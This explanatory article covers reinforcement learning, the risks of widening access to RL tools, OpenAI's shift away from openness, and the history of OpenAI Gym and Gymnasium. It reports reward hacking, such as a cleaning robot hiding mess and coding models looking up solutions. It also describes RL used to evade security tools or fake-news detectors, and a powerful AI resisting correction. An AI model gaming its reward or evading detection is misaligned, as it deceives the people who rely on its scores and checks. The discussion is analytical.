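# Open reinforcement learning tools and the safety effects of wider access

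## What it takes to train an agent by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, the system learns to reproduce right answers that people supply, whereas RL requires only the score. Researchers first demonstrated RL on board games and video games, and companies then adopted it. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists Google's data-centre cooling, Facebook's notifications and J.P. Morgan's electronic trading among the early uses. Since o1, a language model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, RL has also become a main way to improve language models at reasoning and at carrying out tasks on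 a computer.

In 2016, most of the work of training an agent by reinforcement learning still required a well-funded laboratory. Free toolkits, downloadable models and rented hardware have since let students, small firms and hobbyists do much of it. It is hard to say in general whether this makes harm more likely, because the ingredients of a training run have not all become cheaper at the same rate.

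### The training loop

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world. The environment is the game, simulator, computer system or physical setting in which the agent acts during training. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. The reward is the number the learning algorithm uses as a measure of how well the agent did.

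Take a simulated robot that has to find its charging dock. Training goes like this:

1. The simulator reports the robot's position (the observation).
2. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move, and the program draws one. At the start these probabilities are close to random.
3. The simulator carries out the move and returns a reward: 1 if the robot has docked, 0 if it has not.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the robot docks or runs out of time.
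5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that moves from high-scoring runs become more probable, and a new run begins.

A run produces a whole string of rewards, so the algorithm needs a way to turn them into one figure. The usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot docks on its third move, so its rewards are 0, 0, 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A robot that docks on its sixth move also receives a single reward of 1, but its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Discounting therefore gives shorter routes a higher return without a separate reward for speed.

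The choice of γ can therefore create risks, because it sets the agent's time horizon. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a policy paper in the newsletter Interconnects, lists the choice of time horizon among the main sources of risk in RL, because an agent with a short horizon can shift harm onto others or into a future that barely affects its return.

Step 5 is where the learning happens. In one simple family of methods, called policy gradients, the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and the algorithm changes them after each action a that the agent took in situation s:

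θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters in to make that action more probable, and α sets the step size. The baseline b is often an average return. If the two robot runs above are the only ones, the average is 0.70, so the update weights the quick run by +0.11 and the slow one by −0.11. Over thousands of runs, the agent comes to favor the quick route.

Language models are trained with the same loop. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as a task, a set of permitted actions (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents), a grader that scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights. The grader is often a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check, such as a unit test, used instead of human judgement. Several algorithms, including GRPO, compare many attempts at the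 same task. As the arithmetic above shows, the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because each score then equals the average. The interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time.

### The ingredients of a training run

Whittlestone and colleagues name four conditions under which RL with neural networks works best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward that the agent cannot easily game, plenty of fast interaction, and a lot of computing power. They were writing before language-model agents, which add a fifth requirement, a capable model to start from. Somebody also has to know how to put it all together. A fuller list has six items:

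- An environment in which the agent can act and fail many times over.
- A reward that tracks what the designer is after.
- Learning code. An RL framework is reusable software that connects an environment, a learning algorithm and the hardware. OpenAI Gym gave the field a common interface between agent and environment, so that people could swap one part without rewriting the others.
- A starting model. A simulated robot can begin from a network with random parameters. A language-model agent begins from a model that somebody has already trained on huge amounts of text, often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.
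- Compute, or time on suitable chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written FLOP.
- Expertise, which includes noticing that a run has gone wrong.

Access can widen for one of the things needed to train an agent while another stays scarce. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes availability from access, pointing out that a developer may publish every component of a system and many of the people it affects may still be unable to access it. For example, free learning code is of little use to someone with no environment to connect it to.

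Compute is the usual example of what stays scarce, but the amount needed depends on the stage of training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further with RL skips pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from text. Another organisation has already paid for that stage, leaving only the RL run, which can cost a little or a great deal depending on the model and the task. Building a large model from scratch is out of reach for most people. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found computing power to be one of the most critical barriers to pre-training, even for well-funded organisations. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) grants that people can run smaller open models on their own machines, but argues that taking a meaningful part in developing models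 needs capital, compute and data infrastructure that most would-be contributors lack.

Environments and tasks have become a market of their own. The prices that Barber and Denain collected come from suppliers to leading AI companies, so they show the top end:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website for an agent to practise on | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
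| One task with its grader | mostly $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute spent on one task during training | about $2,400 |

A hobbyist pays none of the first three if the environment is a free simulator or a folder of code with tests. But the prices give some indication of where the difficulty lies. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Several of their interviewees thought domain knowledge and long practice with current models mattered more for writing tasks than skill in machine learning. If so, a security professional or a drone pilot with modest programming skills may be better prepared to train an agent than a machine-learning student who knows neither field.

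### Accidents

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a system's behaviour or failure. RL is prone to accidents for reasons that have been known for a decade. The first is that the designer specifies a score, not the behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. A robot can also cause damage without reward hacking. One rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the score does not include the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for everything else in the room that might break.

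More careful design can prevent less of this than one would hope, according to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward (the score used in training) unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, an imperfect proxy and the true reward can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every action the same score and so teaches nothing. The theorem shows that a bad policy with a good score exists, but not that a particular training run will find it, and a weak agent in a simple environment often won't. Still, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the risk as particularly acute in RL because agents can exploit even small imperfections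 in a reward. It proposes training against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A coding model may, for example, look up the solution or find a later version of the project with the bug already fixed. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such exploits. A large company can pay for those iterations, but a newcomer using a free framework gets the same learning algorithm without the checking. This is probably the most direct way wider access could cause more accidents.

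Exploration is the other weak point. An agent finds good actions by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them will be bad. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that an agent has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. A mistake in a video game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Amodei and colleagues describe the usual precautions: a hard-coded manoeuvre that overrides the policy near the ground, a restriction to airspace where even the worst action leaves time for a rescue, and a human who approves risky moves. Each has limits. For example, the override works only for dangers the designer thought of, and a human cannot keep up with thousands of exploratory actions.

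Most people let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a physical machine, where the agent meets conditions that the simulator left out. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that such an agent may do well in simulation and fail catastrophically outside it. They also expect fewer public warning signs, since all the early failures happen in private.

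For an agent that acts on a computer, the equivalent precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives restricted internet access and file permissions as typical measures. These depend on correct setup, and an agent in training will try a great many actions that could expose any mistakes.

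### Misuse

Misuse is harm intended by the person who trains or uses the system. RL raises this concern because an automatic check can replace a dataset of examples, which is also what makes RL useful. Teaching a model a skill by imitation requires a collection of examples of people doing it well, and for many harmful skills no such collection is public. With RL, a program that checks for success may be enough. Whittlestone and colleagues cite the case of an attacker who runs the RL loop against security tools, compares different approaches and keeps the one that evades them best. They expected better simulators and more data-efficient algorithms to put this within reach of small groups. Defenders can run the same loop, and Whittlestone and colleagues left open which side would gain more.

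The check works only if someone can measure the harmful outcome cheaply and many times over, which is easy when the outcome occurs in software and much harder when it occurs in the physical world. The starting model must also succeed occasionally, because it can't learn if every attempt scores zero. An amateur with a good grader and a weak model will therefore make very little progress, so releasing a stronger open-weight model may help a would-be attacker more than releasing better RL code.

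The line between accident and misuse is not always clear. If someone skips an obvious safety test and causes harm without intending to, the result is an accident, but they are still to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object more fundamentally that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, a careless engineer or a malicious user, and leave out the incentives and conditions that made that step likely. They would ask, among other things, whether a technology creates capabilities that spread easily and serve both good and bad ends, which is a fair description of open RL tools. Cheaper training increases the number of people whose carelessness or malice could cause harm, even if it makes no individual more careless or malicious.

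### Four questions for each case

The first question about any case is who could do it, which includes more people than those who did. If a doctoral student with one graphics card managed something, many others could have too.

Published figures for the cost of training an agent tend to cover only the final successful run. Whittlestone and colleagues note that developers tune RL settings by training many models. The failed attempts also cost money, as do the environment and months of someone's time.

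The next question is what went wrong. The cause may be an accident or misuse, and the harm may be confined to a computer system or include physical injury. In some cases nothing went wrong, and the concern is what other people could do with the same method.

The last and hardest question is whether wider access to RL tools changed the odds of harm. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same test works for a toolkit or a framework. The best evidence would be an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the tool. Such a study is rarely available after an incident, so one has to ask instead whether the same people could have got the same result with an ordinary program, a commercial product or a model that somebody else had trained. Wider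 access can also lower the odds of harm if it lets more people find faults and build defences. An RL-trained machine can also hurt someone for reasons unrelated to who was able to train it, such as a loose bolt or a missing guard rail.

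## OpenAI and the argument over open release

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in funding commitments. OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. A little over three years later, it withheld a language model for fear of misuse. In 2026, Musk and Altman faced each other in court over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose.

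### The founding promise

The founders' main public worry was that one company or person might control the most powerful AI. At the launch Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He thought it would be far worse if a single AI, much stronger than any other, went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Scott Alexander quotes the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), an essay against the plan. Altman's answer works only if well-meaning users have systems about as capable as Dr. Evil's and defending is about as easy as attacking, and neither condition is obviously met.

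Openness also had practical uses. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that later came out in litigation. In May 2015, Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

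OpenAI's founders never planned to share everything. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the launch announcement as calling for AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", and it is unclear when or why the word was removed.

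On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted the point. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still wanted to share everything for the time being because that helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

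In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a similar answer for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. An undated OpenAI mission page also mentions future procedures for keeping technologies private for safety reasons, and says the company will not keep information private for private benefit. The later change was therefore less of a reversal than it looked, though anyone who had heard only Altman's promise at the launch had good reason to expect more openness.

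### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but held back the trained weights of its larger versions because it feared people would mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. GPT-2 learned by predicting text, without reinforcement learning, but the dispute over its release shaped how researchers argue about releasing any AI tool.

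OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces that phrase to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later, so that the maker has time to write a patch. With GPT-2 it was less clear who would use the delay, or for what, because the weakness was readers' trust in written text, which no one company could fix.

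Many critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released the code so that others could study the threat and prepare defences. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. When he later released his team's model, he accepted that they were and said researchers therefore needed access to them.

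The Brown replication, in which two master's students rebuilt the model, is good evidence that a delay of some months would not have stopped a government. It doesn't show much about people with bad intentions and no training in machine learning, who had to wait until somebody published the weights.

### The lawsuit

Money was the other reason for the change. OpenAI (2024) says that in early 2017 its leaders began calculating how much computing power human-level AI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Musk left in February 2018 after a disagreement over who would control a for-profit company. OpenAI set one up in 2019, and according to Michigan Public (2026), Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023.

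Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his complaint (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied by publishing the "Yup" email as proof that Musk had never expected it to open-source human-level AI. It said its mission was to ensure that human-level AI benefits all of humanity, and that it was advancing this by giving people broad access to its tools, including a free version that hundreds of millions use. This access differs from the kind Altman promised in 2015, because OpenAI can watch how people use a product on its own servers, can cut them off, and decides how much further training of the model to allow.

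The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money. OpenAI also denied ever having promised to remain a non-profit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

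The emails support OpenAI's claim that Musk accepted less sharing, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI has honored its mission page's pledge not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, according to OPB, and a company that valuable has commercial as well as safety reasons to keep its methods secret. Outsiders can't easily tell which reasons decided a given case.

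### Careless developers

Alexander's essay is about superintelligence, and he worries more about carelessness than malice. He imagines two developers, Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and so wins any fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing it.

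The argument depends on two more premises. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from cow-level to far superhuman intelligence in weeks, too fast for anyone to build a counterweight. The other is that control is difficult, because a powerful AI may pursue a goal its makers did not intend and resist correction. Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. But he concludes that the benefits are too small to justify the risk, since competitors and governments have coped with would-be monopolists before, including Microsoft, which once looked unbeatable.

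The best reply is that a published design is of little use to Dr. Amoral without a data centre. Sutskever's own summary of the essay included the condition that the unscrupulous developer has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) also tied the first human-level AI to the scale of computing resources. OpenAI's later estimate of billions of dollars a year strengthens this reply. The reply does not apply to published weights, because the developer that released them has already done the expensive computation.

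The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander drew on, examined the question more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected almost any increase in openness to do good in the near term, but he worried about the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, more teams will be close to the leader. The leader then can't stop for six months to finish a safety mechanism, or accept one that makes its AI a hundred times slower, without losing the lead to a less careful team. He added that a large enough group of competitors will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

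If each of n teams independently has a probability p of making a disastrous mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, that is about 1% for 10 teams and about 63% for 1,000. Real teams are not independent, and p may fall as people share what they learn, but p must fall about as fast as n rises to keep the risk constant.

Bostrom also questioned Altman's hope that many AIs would hold each other in check, because teams that share code may build near-copies of the same system, all with the same flaw.

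Bostrom counted wider engagement as a benefit of openness. He thought outside scrutiny might help safety work more than capability work, because an AI's abilities are tested constantly, while developers can more easily fool themselves about its safety. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, and was more doubtful about code and science. Even there he saw little harm in sharing early, because the information would spread anyway before the critical stage. A laboratory could start open and close later, much as Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom recognised that if a developer can reverse its openness, outsiders can't treat it as a credible commitment to share the benefits, which was one of the main reasons to want openness. Musk's lawsuit is roughly the dispute one would expect from such an arrangement.

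Critics soon applied the race argument to OpenAI itself. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that by sharing its results, the company made it easier to create more rivals to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. The race argument has little bearing on a student with a free simulator, who is not racing to build superintelligence and can do only limited damage. But the concern about numbers still applies to ordinary RL tools, because a larger pool of users will probably include more people who are less committed to safety.

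### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe asked a narrower question, whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps capable groups that had not quite reached it, code helps less capable ones, and model weights help anyone who can't afford the training run.

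It also matters to defenders how many people will work on a fix, whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. All three favor defenders when the flaw is in software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

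Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people are not going to stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a researcher could accept their argument and still publish.

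The premise about social habits is the obvious weak point. An RL agent that breaks into computers attacks software, which people can patch, and the companies running the large platforms employ many AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that such companies may well be the first to discover an attack. But their discussion of detection suggests that releasing a detector can help attackers. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through a detector, the ones that got past it were harder to catch, unless the team retrained the detector on many of the new articles. With RL, an attacker can train a model to write articles that evade detection, using a free detector as the reward.

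### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make the dispute measurable. Their version of marginal risk counts only intentional misuse, and the baseline is closed models or existing technologies such as web search. In symbols:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people will attempt a certain fraud with or without a new model, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm is $200,000. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300,000, so the marginal risk is $100,000. If the model also leads another 500 people to try, the total is $450,000 and the marginal risk is $250,000. A fair estimate therefore has to count both the new criminals and the help given to existing ones.

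*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework. For GPT-2 they might have looked like this:

1. Specify the threat. Someone floods a shopping site with machine-written reviews.
2. Estimate the risk without the model. Sellers can already pay people to write fake reviews.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and checks that the reviewer bought the product.
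4. Give evidence of what the release adds, for example how many more convincing reviews a seller gets per dollar.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In 2019 OpenAI mostly discussed step 1, the Brown students step 2 and the Grover team step 5. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in later work on open models, and think it explains why the debate was so contentious. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws.

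They distinguish between open and closed models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall them or see what people do with them. Users can also train the safeguards away, although this is sometimes possible with closed models too. The benefits they see in open models are competition, privacy for users who run a model on their own machines, and easier research. Closed models hinder research because companies retire old versions and filter their outputs.

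Shevlane and Dafoe had already rejected part of this reasoning. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that it adds little to what is already out. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both points and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If each release enables 10% more people than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the number of people will have grown to about 2.6 times what it was. This cumulative growth seems to be the most serious problem with using marginal risk to guide policy, because marginal risk is a good measure of the effect of a single release but a poor measure of the effect of releasing repeatedly.

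Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Weak evidence of danger does not show that open models are safe, particularly when few people have looked. Their definition also leaves out accidents.

### More accidents or more misuse

The claim that more users will cause more accidents needs different evidence from the claim that more users will bring more misuse. Either could be true without the other, though people often conflate them when they discuss wider access.

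Whittlestone and colleagues make the best case for the first as it applies to RL. They argue that an agent learns by making mistakes, that small errors in a reward can have large effects, and that nobody has adequate methods for verifying that a trained agent is safe. They conclude that the danger is uneven progress, with RL spreading into energy supply or transport before the safety problems are solved. One of their examples is that multiplying every reward by a constant can significantly change the result of training, although it does not change which behaviour scores best. The update rule for policy gradients suggests why. If all rewards are ten times larger, so are G and b, and each step moves the parameters ten times as far. A newcomer who copies published code and changes the scoring from 1 point to 10 may get a much less stable agent without knowing it.

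The main counterargument comes from the same paper. Better simulators and algorithms that need less data let more people train agents, but they also mean that fewer mistakes happen in the physical world. Whether accidents increase depends on which effect is larger, and Whittlestone and colleagues give no accident figures to support their forecast.

A test of the claim would compare the number of accidents per user or per deployed agent among newcomers with the number at established laboratories. A count of incidents is not enough, because it can rise even as the rate falls. If the number of users grows tenfold and the rate halves, accidents grow fivefold. A higher rate among newcomers would support the claim, and so would investigators repeatedly tracing accidents to missing checks that a large laboratory would have made. The claim would be weaker if the serious accidents happened mostly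 at companies that could have built their own tools, or if outside users found and repaired faults fast enough to bring the total down.

The most direct evidence on misuse is an uplift study, using either the harmful task itself or a safe stand-in for it. Records of real attacks would also help if they showed that the attackers relied on an open tool and had no substitute. The Goldilocks zone predicts more specifically that the increase in misuse should come from moderately skilled attackers, with little change among complete beginners or among governments, which can manage without the tool. The claim looks weaker if attackers mostly turn out to use commercial products and ordinary programs, or if defenders make better use of the tool than attackers do. A demonstration that someone could do harm with an open tool is weak evidence, because it covers only the first of the six steps.

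Accidents and misuse also call for different remedies. A developer can reduce accidents with safer default settings or clearer warnings, which most users will welcome, but someone who intends harm will remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that if the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers could delay publication until they have fixed it. A staged release like GPT-2's would make more sense in that case than it did against fake news, for which no fix was expected.

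## OpenAI Gym and Gymnasium

On 27 April 2016, less than five months after promising to share its work, OpenAI released a free toolkit called OpenAI Gym. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI wants you to train your AI bots* (2016) called it the first step towards keeping that promise. Gym consisted of practice tasks and a standard way to connect them to a learning algorithm, which users had to supply.

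### Before Gym

Researchers had free environments before 2016. The Arcade Learning Environment turned Atari 2600 games into RL problems in 2013, and the RL-Glue package offered a common interface as early as 2009. But OpenAI complained that the existing collections lacked variety and were often difficult to set up. To test an algorithm on both a video game and a simulated robot, a researcher had to get two packages working and write separate code to connect the algorithm to each.

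Supervised learning has fewer compatibility problems, because a folder of labelled pictures works with almost any image classifier. A reinforcement learning environment, however, is a program. The Farama Foundation (2022), the non-profit that now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, points out that such a program has to run on the user's operating system and processor, stay compatible with new versions of other software and work with the user's learning code.

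Results were also hard to compare. If one laboratory ends a pole-balancing run when the pole tilts by 12° and another waits until 24°, the same score means different things. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) promised to give an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changed. For example, version 0 of the pole-balancing task stops after 200 steps and version 1 after 500, so a score of 200 is perfect on version 0 but mediocre on version 1.

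Gym came with a website where users could post their results. RL has no hidden test set, so a user can tune an algorithm until it does well on one task and badly on everything else. Brockman and colleagues therefore asked users for a write-up and a link to their code, so that others could judge whether a method worked in general. The project's only help with the cost of compute was $250 of Amazon cloud credit, which OpenAI offered to selected users who were short of computing power.

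### The interface, on CartPole

CartPole is the usual first exercise. A hinge joins an upright pole to a cart, and the agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. An episode, or single attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre, or after 500 steps.

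The user's program needs two commands. The `reset` command puts the cart near the centre with the pole almost upright and returns the first observation. The `step` command takes an action (0 for left, 1 for right), advances the simulation by a fiftieth of a second, and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

The table shows three steps of one episode. The starting values come from an example in the Farama Foundation's documentation, and the later values follow from the equations of motion that Myriad, another simulation library, uses for the same task. Negative numbers mean left, and the angles are in degrees instead of Gym's radians.

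| Push | Cart position (m) | Cart velocity (m/s) | Pole angle (°) | Angular velocity (°/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | −0.038 | −0.024 | −0.54 | 2.7 | – |
| Right | −0.038 | 0.171 | −0.49 | −14.3 | 1 |
| Left | −0.035 | −0.024 | −0.77 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Left | −0.035 | −0.219 | −0.72 | 18.9 | 1 |

The push to the right was a mistake because it moved the cart out from under a pole that already leaned left, and the pole began to fall faster. Two pushes to the left brought the cart back under it. A program that pushed right every time from the same start would fail on the ninth step, after 0.18 seconds, with a total reward of 9 out of a possible 500.

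The learning algorithm gets four numbers and a reward and returns a 0 or a 1, with no information about carts, poles or gravity. Each environment also specifies the format of its observations and actions, so a program can read these and build a neural network with the right number of inputs and outputs. This lets one interface connect many algorithms to many environments. For 10 algorithms and 50 environments, a standard reduces the connecting code from up to 500 pieces, one for each pair, to 60, because each algorithm and each environment has to fit the interface only once.

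An algorithm that chooses from a short list of actions can't set the exact angle of a steering wheel without some conversion. Gymnasium, Gym's successor, supplies small adapters for many such mismatches. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* shows one that turns a 96-by-96 colour image into a plain list of 27,648 numbers. Even when the formats match, the agent may not learn anything.

People have connected a wide range of simulators to the Gym interface. Gym-TORAX's *RL Users* shows the interface's standard loop controlling a simulation of the plasma in a fusion reactor, and *QuadSim* (2022) puts a four-rotor drone simulator behind the interface so that users can try many algorithms on it. An RL student can train an agent to fly the drone without being able to derive its equations of motion, and the engineer who builds the simulator doesn't need to know much about RL.

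### How the tools spread

Other groups soon supplied the algorithms that Gym had left out. *Stable-Baselines3*, by Raffin, Hill and colleagues, provides free versions of the standard ones, checked against earlier reference code. The example on PyPI's *stable-baselines3* page uses five lines of Python to train an agent on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task. It trains the agent for 10,000 steps, or a little over three minutes of simulated time, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The user can run a different experiment by changing the name of the algorithm or environment. Several of the developers work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose *Stable Baselines3* page also lists a companion collection of trained agents and tuned settings. The tuned settings may be the most useful part for a beginner, since finding good ones normally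 takes many failed runs.

The robot tasks were less open at first because they ran on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was proprietary in 2016. OpenAI could only point users to free trial licences. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free, and published its source code the following year. From then on, a student could train a simulated walking robot without paying for any software. Newer robot simulators run on graphics processors, which has made training much faster.

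According to the Farama Foundation, OpenAI stopped maintaining Gym entirely in late 2020, and in many cases it no longer installed properly. OpenAI gave outside volunteers control of the code in early 2021. On 25 October 2022 the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation and released Gymnasium, a continuation of Gym. Most projects that were up to date could switch by changing one line of code. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025. The volunteers are still working on Gymnasium, and they released version 1.3.0 on 22 April 2026 (Farama Foundation, *gymnasium 1.3.0*, 2026).

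The handover exposed a mistake that Gym had helped to spread. The old `step` command returned the same "done" signal whether the agent had failed or run out of time. Many algorithms estimate a situation's value, which is the discounted reward still to come. In a task where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it balances a pole, the value is 0 after the pole falls. But if the pole is still upright when time runs out, the agent could have continued. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall records a value of 1 for the last step instead of 100. Since the observation does not include the time, the agent learns conflicting values for the same position.

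Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for a popular kind of RL tutorial correctly distinguished between the two ways an episode can end. The maintainers split the end-of-episode signal into "terminated", for an ending that is part of the task, and "truncated", for one imposed by an outside limit. They rejected alternatives that would have let old programs run unchanged, because nobody would then have noticed the error. The distinction can also affect safety. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that has a fixed number of laps to drive. If the finish counts as termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash, whereas under truncation it has to drive as though the race will continue.

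Bostrom worried that developers who share code will also share its flaws. This was a small, harmless example, but users also got the fix through the same shared library.

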